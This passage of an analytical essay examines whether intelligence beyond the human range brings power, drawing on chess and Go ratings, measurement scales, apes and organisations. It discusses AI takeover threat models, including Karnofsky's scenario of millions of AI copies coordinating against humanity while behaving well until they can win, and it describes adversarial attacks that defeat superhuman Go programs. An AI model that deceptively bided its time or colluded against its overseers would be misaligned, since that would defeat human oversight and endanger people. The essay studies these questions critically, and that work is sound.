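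A player 400 points ahead should score about 91 per cent, and one 2,000 points ahead should lose about one point in 100,000 games.

Grace compares this gap with the one between an amateur and a program that moves at random, which she estimates at 400 to 2,800 points. The human range is therefore between about 0.7 and five times as wide as the range below it. She adds that programs reached amateur level in the 1950s, roughly when AI research began, and champion level in 1997. If the human range were really narrow, programs should have crossed it in less than forty years.

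The figure for random play is uncertain, since Grace took it from guesses on a question-and-answer site for chess players. Chess ratings also reflect a lot besides intelligence. A grandmaster has usually studied since childhood, while the worst player may have learned the rules recently, so practice must account for much of the gap.

The bigger problem is that Grace measures the human range against the space below it, while the range reply is about the space above. AI Impacts, the research project that published her list, gives figures for both in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A beginner has a rating of around 800, the highest human rating on record was 2,882, and the best program in July 2020 had 3,558. That program was 676 points above the best human, about a third of the distance from the best human down to a beginner. People cover about three-quarters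 of the scale between a beginner and that program. These comparisons are approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit to chess strength, so nobody can say what share of the possible scale people cover.

### Similar brains and different performance

Yudkowsky put the village idiot close to Einstein on the scale of intelligence because their brains share a design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, described the forecast people draw from this. If the least and most intelligent humans are almost identical, AI should cross the human range "in a blink", without spending years as an employable but limited worker. She called the argument superficially plausible.

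AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates performance (how well someone does a task) from development effort (how hard it would be to build a machine that does the task equally well). People differ widely in performance. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners need, though their bodies have nearly the same design. AI Impacts admits that it isn't clear how common such large differences are, or how far they reflect general ability rather than training.

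It uses genetics to explain how similar brains can perform so differently. Every generation is born with new mutations, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually. People will therefore differ noticeably in ability whether or not a better brain is hard to design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a living one, but nobody would conclude that an AI at the level of a brain-dead person is almost at the level of a living one.

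If this is right, defenders can't infer from similar brains that people perform similarly. It would also weaken MIRI's argument that engineers should easily outdo the genetic shuffling that produced Einstein. Perhaps Einstein's brain had unusually few faults, in which case we can learn little from it about how to improve on a brain with none. But the argument helps sceptics less than they might hope. AI Impacts says that wide variation among people is little evidence of how hard it is to go beyond them, and leaves open how far above people the scale extends.

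Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's scale with Grace's data. The scale had once convinced him, and he had cited Go as evidence for it. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an eleven-year-old, and in 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. In Grace's graphs, however, he saw that Go programs had mostly improved gradually before that leap, and that chess programs had climbed through the human range for decades.

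One explanation Alexander considered is that evolution didn't build brains for chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow despite the powerful hardware. Bad chess players might be using their brains in this way, while good ones have found a more direct way to use the same hardware. He objected that people drive with abilities that evolution did build, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, yet the self-driving cars of 2017 seemed stuck somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

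Alexander thought the data could also all be explained by an immense human range, though he found this hard to believe. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that improved by a fixed number of points a year would spend most of its history inside the human range. If this explanation is right, the range reply fails, because people differ enough in intelligence for its power to show.

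### How long machines took to cross

AI Impacts published pages in October 2020 estimating crossing times for draughts, Go, StarCraft (a strategy video game) and image classification, as well as chess.

| Task | Part of the human range | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to above the best human | about 1956–1994 | about 38 |
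| Go | Beginner to above the best human | before 1987–2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | from 1998 | about 21 |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | about 2012–2015 | 3 |

The chess figure ends in 2006 because a program's rating first passed the highest human rating that year, nine years after Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov. The starting point is less certain, since it comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to have given a source.

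Recent systems have moved faster. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that when the test was new in late 2023, experts scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39 per cent. Within roughly a year, the best models had passed the experts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that models took 18 months to go from barely beating random guessing, with GPT-4, to outperforming people with PhDs in the subject.

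In competitive programming, AI went from the middle of the field in a school pupils' contest to beating top human programmers in about two years. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an OpenAI system reached the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, under the same conditions as the human contestants. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model came second in the division for open-ended problems at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. That year, the company's models weren't good enough to enter the division for problems with exact solutions. In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions, solving all five exact problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve.

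Olympiad contestants are already among the best young programmers in their countries, so this crossing covered only the top part of the range. Margondai and colleagues conclude that machines have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years. They limit this conclusion to well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and they warn that models may have seen some test questions during training. Newly written contest problems largely avoid that risk.

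These times don't by themselves show that the range is narrow, because crossing time depends on speed as well as width. Companies now spend vastly more on AI than anybody spent on chess programs in 1957, so AI might cross even a wide range quickly. The chess record is more informative because it has ratings as well as dates. Chess programs improved at about the same rate within the human range as above it, gaining about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020.

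### One model on two scales

Evidence about the width of the human range is only as good as the scale used, because the same people can look nearly equal on one scale and very unequal on another. Suppose four scientists make 1, 2, 4 and 8 discoveries in their careers, and two psychologists each invent a scale for the scientists' ability.

| Scientist | Ability on scale A | Ability on scale B | Discoveries |
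|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 101 | 2 | 2 |
| Chen | 102 | 4 | 4 |
| Dara | 103 | 8 | 8 |

On scale A, Dara is only 3 per cent more able than Ana but makes eight times as many discoveries, so people differ slightly and the returns to ability are steep. On scale B, Dara is eight times as able as Ana and makes eight times as many discoveries, so people differ greatly and the returns are proportional. The psychologists have the same model, though they may think they disagree. Scale B is 2 to the power of (A − 100), and switching from scale A to scale B turns a steep curve into a straight line. Both scales put the scientists in the same order and fit their records perfectly, so counting more discoveries could never show which is right.

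The choice of scale matters when someone extrapolates. Suppose a defender predicts a machine as far above Dara as Dara is above Ana. The machine would score 106 and make 64 discoveries on scale A, but it would score 15 and make 15 discoveries on scale B. So someone who predicts a machine "far above Einstein" must choose a scale before the prediction is definite.

Shockley's account of his researchers has the same structure. He suggested that a scientist's output is the product of about eight separate abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop. A scientist who is 50 per cent better than another at all eight would then produce about 25 times as much. One reader could call that a modest difference in ability with steep returns, and another could call it a huge difference in ability, while agreeing on all the facts.

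Alexander ran into the same difficulty with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The quotient is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2), and he didn't know which to use. He also noted that two kinds of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do, although the elephant is more than a billion billion times heavier than the bacterium.

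Even the order of human groups can come out wrong when the comparison includes machines. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on a scale that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had built to rank AI models and tests by difficulty. Average people scored 0.55, experts in a field 2.54 and top performers 4.53, which put the experts exactly halfway between the other two groups. But the Lab got this result only by leaving out 8 of the 38 tests. With all 38 included, average people scored above the experts, because they had mostly taken common-sense tests that people find easy and AI models had found hard. The Lab attributes this partly to missing data, and most of its groups had only two to four scores each.

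All this weakens the constant-slope version of the range reply, because almost any steadily rising curve can be made straight by choosing the scale afterwards. The prediction that more intelligent people have at least slightly more power doesn't depend on the scale, since it concerns only order, but the predictions about how much power a machine would gain do.

The choice of scale is less of a problem for the threshold version, which is the claim that nobody of human ability could overcome everyone else, but some more intelligent mind could. This is also a claim about order, so changing the units doesn't affect whether it is true.

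### Correcting for a range of unknown width

Statisticians can run the formula for restriction of range backwards, to estimate a correlation over the full range from one in a narrow sample. Let *r*′ be the correlation among people and *k* the number of times wider the full spread of ability is than the human spread. The correlation over the full range is then

*r* = *r*′*k* / √(1 − *r*′² + *r*′²*k*²)

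Take the correlation of 0.26 from the earlier example. The answer depends heavily on *k*.

| Full spread compared with human spread | Correlation over the full range | Share of variation in power that intelligence explains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.47 | 22 per cent |
| 5 times | 0.80 | 64 per cent |
| 10 times | 0.94 | 88 per cent |

A sceptic could accept the top row, where most of the variation in power comes from something other than intelligence, while a defender would want the bottom row. But *k* is a guess, and it changes with the scale even when everyone agrees which minds to include.

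Suppose the full population consists of the four scientists and some machines, the best of which scores 110 on scale A and therefore 1,024 on scale B. The distance from top to bottom can serve as a rough measure of spread. On scale A, the scientists span 3 points and the whole population 10, so *k* is about 3.3 and the corrected correlation is 0.67. On scale B they span 7 points and the whole population 1,023, so *k* is about 146 and the corrected correlation is above 0.999. Nobody has learned anything new about the scientists or the machines in between. (The observed correlation would usually change with the scale too. And the formula assumes a straight line, which can be right on at most one of these two scales.)

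A defender who says that the human range is a tenth of the full range has therefore chosen a scale, usually without saying so. If the defender chose that scale only because it makes intelligence look powerful, the correction is circular, because its result was assumed in the choice of scale.

### Scales that leave out the outcome

To avoid circularity, we need to measure ability by something other than the money or power it is supposed to explain. IQ scores are of limited use for this because testers assign them by rank, so a score shows how many people someone outscored but not by how much.

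Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a more careful scale for AI, which also starts from people. They grade a task by the share of the world's population that could do it, and each step up the scale divides that share by a fixed factor. If the factor is 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. They point out that measurement scales generally rest on agreement, as the metre did, and that people could agree on one for mental abilities too. But with a factor of 10, a task that only one living person could do would be just below level 10, and a task that nobody could do would have no level. The scale would be good for comparing AI systems with people but poor for measuring how far those systems had gone beyond people, which is what the range reply needs.

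Brain size is at least a physical quantity. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The men's range of 450 cubic centimetres is not much smaller than the 550 between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's. But Alexander calls brain size a very weak proxy, and he expects most harmful mutations to make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. A computer program also has no brain volume, so this scale can't measure the machines that the argument is about.

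Development effort applies to machines, and it is the right scale for Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would pass quickly from the village idiot to Einstein. But it measures how soon a machine will reach some level, while the range reply is about how much power the machine would have at that level. Effort also has no natural unit, and the human range would have a different width in years, money or researchers' hours.

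Compute, the amount of calculation a system does, has a true zero and continues past the human range. Researchers could measure how many times more compute a chess program needs to match a champion than to match a mediocre player. That multiple would be the width of the human range, and they could then increase compute by the same multiple from the champion's level. But better methods change how much compute a given level of play requires. Readers of Alexander's essay noted that an early version of the Go program AlphaGo used about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, while the stronger version that later beat the champion Ke Jie ran on a single machine. Compute is therefore a fair scale only when the method stays the same.

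Win rates are the most promising scale, because people and machines can play the same contest and be rated together. A 400-point Elo gap means odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or programs that no human can beat. Elo is also a convention (Grace's 2,000 points could equally be written as odds of 100,000 to one), but everyone is rated by the same one, and players can't adjust it after seeing who became rich. But ratings depend on the contest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) gave one OpenAI model ratings from 1,840 to 2,235 on different types of programming contest, a gap of almost 400 points within a single skill.

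Researchers could test the constant-slope version by measuring win rates in one setting and money or influence in another. Its defender would have to name the contests in advance, and they should be ones where skill plausibly helps someone gain power, which rules out chess. Researchers could then run a single AI system with different amounts of compute, so that its ratings spread from below the human range to well above it, and give each copy the same starting money and permissions. The copies would vary more in ability than people do, without the differences in family wealth and schooling that confound the human data. If each 400 rating points brought roughly as much extra money above the human range as within it, the constant-slope version would have passed a test that it could have failed.

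## Evidence from other species and from organisations

Evidence about the power of intelligence can also come from other species and from organisations. Chimpanzees and elephants are less intelligent than people, while companies, governments and the scientific community can do things that no individual can. These comparisons cover much wider gaps than any between two people, so a narrow human range is no reason to ignore them. Their weakness is that chimpanzees and companies differ from a person in many ways besides intelligence.

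### Humans and chimpanzees

The defenders' favourite example is the gap between humans and other apes. People are more intelligent than chimpanzees, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide. Grace notes that introductions to AI risk often start here, with the argument that humanity beat the other species by being more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than humanity would beat it in turn.

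Grace thinks this gets the cause wrong. She imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this mostly to the intelligence of other people, who made discoveries, saved them and passed them on, and built banks and communication networks through which millions of people can coordinate. Without these, Grace writes, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

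Barak and Edelman also suspect that people's skill at passing on knowledge matters more than the gap in intelligence between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. They say Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and had more to build on, not that he was cleverer. They roughly estimate that the scientific revolution multiplied world economic output by 10,000, although people had the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. If power can grow that much while brains stay the same, the power gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor measure of what individual intelligence contributes.

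Grace applies the objection to AI. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and she points out that recruiting von Neumann didn't make the work quick. She therefore sees no reason to expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of existing technology, but that technology won't be twice as good as everyone else's.

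Defenders can reply that intelligence made culture possible. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Bostrom's observation that animals can't match human abilities even after intense training by human instructors. A chimpanzee called Nim, for example, had access to human culture but couldn't absorb much of it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace arranged for people to raise Nim and teach him sign language, hoping to show that an ape could form sentences. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

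This is a good reply, but it only shows that a mind needs a certain amount of intelligence to benefit from culture, not that more intelligence than that brings more power. The crucial difference between humans and other primates may also be narrower than general intelligence. Grace suggests that the small changes separating them may include some that mainly help communication. AI systems that learn language from people already have that benefit, so they can't repeat the human leap by acquiring it.

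Barak and Edelman explain the leap with an idea from computing. Very simple machines can do only some calculations, but a machine that passes a certain threshold is universal, meaning it can do any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Past the threshold, the resources of the whole system matter more than the sophistication of each part. They suggest that humans went through a similar transition, and that individual intelligence hasn't been the bottleneck since language developed. An AI takeover would require a second transition, after which AI would be as far above people as people are above animals.

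The analogy makes a second leap look less likely but doesn't rule one out. Two universal machines can do the same calculations and still differ a millionfold in speed, and a rival that reached the same conclusions as us a million times faster would be dangerous for its speed alone.

Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If so, the culture objection may not change the outcome much. But she cautions that some knowledge isn't written down, such as the know-how built into a factory, and that much of a person's power comes from rights and positions that people could refuse to give to machines. A defender who relies on her guess also changes the claim, because the source of power is now the ability to learn from others and work with them, and a higher score on an intelligence test may be a poor guide to that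 ability.

Human dominance over chimpanzees does not test the claim that intelligence brings power, because everyone knew about it before anyone made the claim. Terrace's experiment was closer to a test. If the chimpanzee Nim had learned as much as a human child, culture alone would have looked like a sufficient explanation of human power, which would have seriously weakened the defenders' case. But Terrace had committed himself to a view about language, and nobody had agreed beforehand to judge a view about AI by the result.

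Comparisons among other animals are less helpful to defenders. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and Davis makes a similar point about elephants and mice. On the constant-slope version, an elephant should have much more power than a gnat, though a gnat's power is hard to measure. If power were flat across other animals and rose suddenly at humans, that would fit a threshold better. But this threshold lies below the human range, so a defender who puts a threshold above Einstein needs a second one. No defender seems to have said beforehand which pattern among animals would count against the claim.

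### Companies and states

Grace also tests the case for AI takeover by putting companies in place of AI systems in the argument. Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future from humanity. Companies do seek power and cause harm, but most people don't expect them to end civilisation. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons for the difference, but then the argument about AI has to include them. Perhaps companies aren't clever or coherent enough, or the people inside them hold them back.

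Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

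Companies are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can react at once, but the company as a whole can help only through procedures it worked out months or years earlier. Companies also coordinate poorly. *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy and bad at passing it up. Their members also have their own interests. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risks wouldn't receive all the benefits.

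These differences are real, but defenders use them only to explain a known result, when they could easily use them to predict something new. If poor coordination holds organisations back, the most tightly coordinated ones should gain power out of proportion to their size. If slowness holds them back, a firm that uses software to make most of its decisions within seconds should pull far ahead of equally well-funded rivals. A historian or an economist could check either prediction. If neither speed nor coordination made much difference, it would be harder to believe that an AI with more of both would dominate.

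Governments may be better organisations to look at than companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that states are the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster to many people, but none has ruled everybody. The reply concludes that the record of governments doesn't clearly support or undermine the case for AI risk.

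The returns themselves are less ambiguous. A state can tax, conscript or imprison almost any individual in its territory, so large-scale organisation brings enormous power over people who lack it. It hasn't brought any single state a decisive strategic advantage, because other states are organised too. A sceptic can fairly say that being superhuman isn't enough to take over the world when several rivals are equally superhuman. But this doesn't show what would happen if one side had a large lead over all the others.

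### Whether organisations count as superintelligent

Whether any of this tests the claim about superintelligence depends on what kind of superintelligence the claim is about. Bostrom describes three.

| Form | What it can do | Do organisations have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | Whatever a human mind can do, but much faster | No, they are often slower than their members |
| Collective superintelligence | Combine many smaller minds so that together they far outperform any existing system | They come closest to this form |
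| Quality superintelligence | Intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice | Mostly no, since they think with human brains |

The differences matter in practice. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly quicker than one. Quality is harder to define, but Grace gives an example in a note. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and none can solve a 10. If extra people don't help, society can't solve a 10 either. The first AI that can is then only a little better than the best human, but already better than all of humanity at that task.

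An organisation's failure to take over the world is therefore almost no evidence about speed or quality. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* treats organisations, together with their computers, as intelligent in their own right. It reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, that organisations aren't as versatile as human beings. A company that designs superb aircraft but can't win at Go is too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence.

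Organisations should provide evidence about the collective form, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Under that definition, no existing organisation can count, however it performs. The threshold version's problem recurs here, because Bostrom's definition doesn't say how large or capable a group would have to be. A defender can avoid this problem by treating collective intelligence as a matter of degree. Organisations range from two people to several million, and researchers can see how much more they achieve as they grow.

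The record of science may be discouraging for defenders of the reply. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, which would mean that total output had hardly changed. But lists of great discoveries tend to have room for only so many entries per century, so this method probably exaggerates the decline.

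The commenter's explanation was that scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, and each later one was harder than the last. This commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. Bostrom thought that digital minds might be able to share memories directly. That would help if scientists' main problem is keeping up with each other, but much less if the remaining discoveries are hard. Nobody in the exchange had said in advance how much output a larger scientific community should produce, so these figures could not have falsified the defenders' claim.

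### The argument from numbers

Collective intelligence could also let AI systems take over even if the narrow-range reply is wrong. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes that AI systems are no more capable than people and asks what would happen if enough of them worked together against humanity. Weak returns to individual intelligence would be no objection to this scenario, since it doesn't require any individual system to be unusually intelligent.

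Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The developer could then use as much computing power as the training had required to run copies instead:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

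That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That number is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, and nothing else changed, there would be 30 million of them. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger total than his, though at a later date. Once developers have a system that can do any job a remote worker can, they will be able to compare the computing power used to train it with the computing power needed to run it. If that ratio allowed only a few thousand copies, the argument would be much weaker. Grace also thought the quantity of new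 cognitive labour was an open question. AI systems probably can't take over the world if it amounts to slightly more than one von Neumann, but they probably can if it amounts to a million present-day civilisations. In one of the futures she describes, AI does only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking when advanced systems first appear, and people have decades to get used to its attempts to gain power.

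Karnofsky's argument depends most on the assumption that the systems work together against humanity, and he leaves the question of why they would for another essay. He also expects them to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a revolution, so a long period of good behaviour would not be evidence against his argument.

Researchers could still test whether large numbers of AI systems can work together effectively. They could give groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies a project that normally takes a whole company, such as writing an operating system, and measure how much more the larger groups get done. If 10,000 copies achieved little more than 100, a population of 300 million would be much less threatening than its size suggests. Researchers could also test whether copies would coordinate against people's wishes, by secretly telling a few to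 sabotage the project and seeing whether the others joined in or reported them. Karnofsky doesn't say which results would change his mind, but his argument is specific enough for others to decide which results would count against it.

*My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, does give odds, though on the slightly different question of how long after the first human-level AI there will be one that could, with its own labs and factories, fit a century of technological progress into a year. It gives a 25 per cent chance of less than two years, 50 per cent of less than ten and 75 per cent of less than fifty. The main reason it gives to expect a longer wait is that new technology usually needs many people tinkering with the old, which is close to Grace's point about the Manhattan Project.

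If that wait is long, the argument from numbers will be tested before the narrow-range reply is. A commenter on *The problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggested that AI systems about as good as people might exist for several years before any that are far better. During those years, people could find out what millions of human-level systems can do together while still debating how powerful a single far better one would be.

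## Superhuman game programs, with equal and unequal forces

Board games give cleaner evidence than animals or companies because a chess program and a person follow the same rules with the same pieces, and anyone can check their ratings against their results. Programs passed the best human players long ago, so games also show what happens when ability goes well beyond the human range.

### Chess on equal terms

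In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives ratings of 3,549 for Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, and 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. The gap is 696 points, so the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(696/400)), or about 0.018 per game. He should get just under two points from a hundred games, probably from a few draws. titotal's own rating is about 1,100, which makes the gap 2,449 points and the expected score about one in 1.3 million. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal thinks the true chance is even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

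Real matches suggest the same thing. The grandmaster Andrew Tang played 44 games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that he scored 4 points, from one win and six draws. By the formula, that is a rating gap of exactly 400 points. Leela was running on a single ordinary graphics card.

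Part of this is true by definition, since ratings come from results and a player with a much higher rating will therefore win more. The discovery was how much room there was above the champions. For all anyone knew before programs overtook them, the best human players were close to perfect, in which case a better program could have done little more than draw with them. Nobody could have settled this by comparing human players with one another. Defenders of the range reply make the same point about intelligence and power.

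Chess also leaves out most of what would make a takeover hard. The rules never change, both sides know them, and both start with equal forces. A program can practise against itself for millions of games without suffering any harm from its losses, whereas a system planning a takeover couldn't rehearse one in the real world. And nobody may help a losing chess player. A defender can reply that chess also leaves out something that would make a takeover easier, since money and influence carry over from one contest to the next, while captured pieces don't.

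### Go programs and the opponents built to beat them

Elo ratings also rely on strength being a single number, and in Go this assumption failed badly. If it held, a program that beats professionals would easily beat an opponent that amateurs can beat.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs play far better than people. One of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and another, KataGo, later beat ELF OpenGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each of these adversaries repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy for its response to any position.

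The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. After KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second adversary against the patched program.

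The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent.

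Yet this adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

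In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing training on such positions, the second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve, and the third was a vision transformer in place of KataGo's type of neural network. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

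| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91 per cent |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a fresh adversary | 512 | 81 per cent |
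| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The 91 per cent came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to capture one in return. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. Human players can barely tell these variations apart and find them all equally easy to stop, but the defended programs had to learn each one separately.

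It was easy to make KataGo safe against any fixed attack, and more search sometimes helped a great deal. The fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. But none of the defences stopped an attacker who could train again, often with a small fraction of the computing power used for the defence. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of Go programs.

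This should encourage sceptics. A system that is superhuman against ordinary opponents may have a flaw that a much weaker opponent can exploit, so its average results may overstate how well it would do against people who prepare for it. A system's developers will usually have a frozen copy to practise on, as Wang and colleagues did.

Defenders can point out that people didn't find the ring attack themselves, even though KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it as a training partner. The weakness came to light only after another program had trained for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor. People may also have blind spots that an AI system could learn to exploit in the same way, by practising on models of human behaviour.

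A rating isn't enough to test the constant-slope version. Its defender predicts that a much more able system will win much more often, and in Go this holds against every opponent except those built to exploit the system. For the test to be fair, whoever runs it has to decide beforehand whether to allow such opponents.

### An amateur with an extra queen

A new AI system that tried to gain power would almost certainly start at a disadvantage. It would have no army and little money, and it would depend on people for electricity and computers. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, model this situation better than ordinary games do.

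The blogger titotal tested how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before a player rated 1,100 could beat it. Chess players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king. The blogger removed some of Stockfish's pieces on the chess site Lichess and played against it at the site's full strength, with a search depth of 22 and one second per move.

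| Stockfish starts without | The amateur's extra material | The amateur's win rate | Rating needed to do as well on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14 per cent | about 2 per cent | about 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 18 per cent | about 50 per cent | about 3,550 |
| A queen | 30 per cent | about 90 per cent | about 3,900 |

With an extra queen, the amateur won the first three games against Stockfish, lost only one of ten, and still won easily when Stockfish had longer to think. With an extra rook, the amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. The amateur also played a few games with an extra knight and lost them all.

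The winning method was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, the amateur starts with 39 points against 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, so the amateur's lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was less useful because a rook starts in the corner and is slow to get into play. Until then, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference by the time the rook could help.

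The samples are small. Nine wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The blogger describes four games with two extra bishops, two won and two lost, which are too few to show much by themselves. But the difference between the queen and rook results is far too large to be luck.

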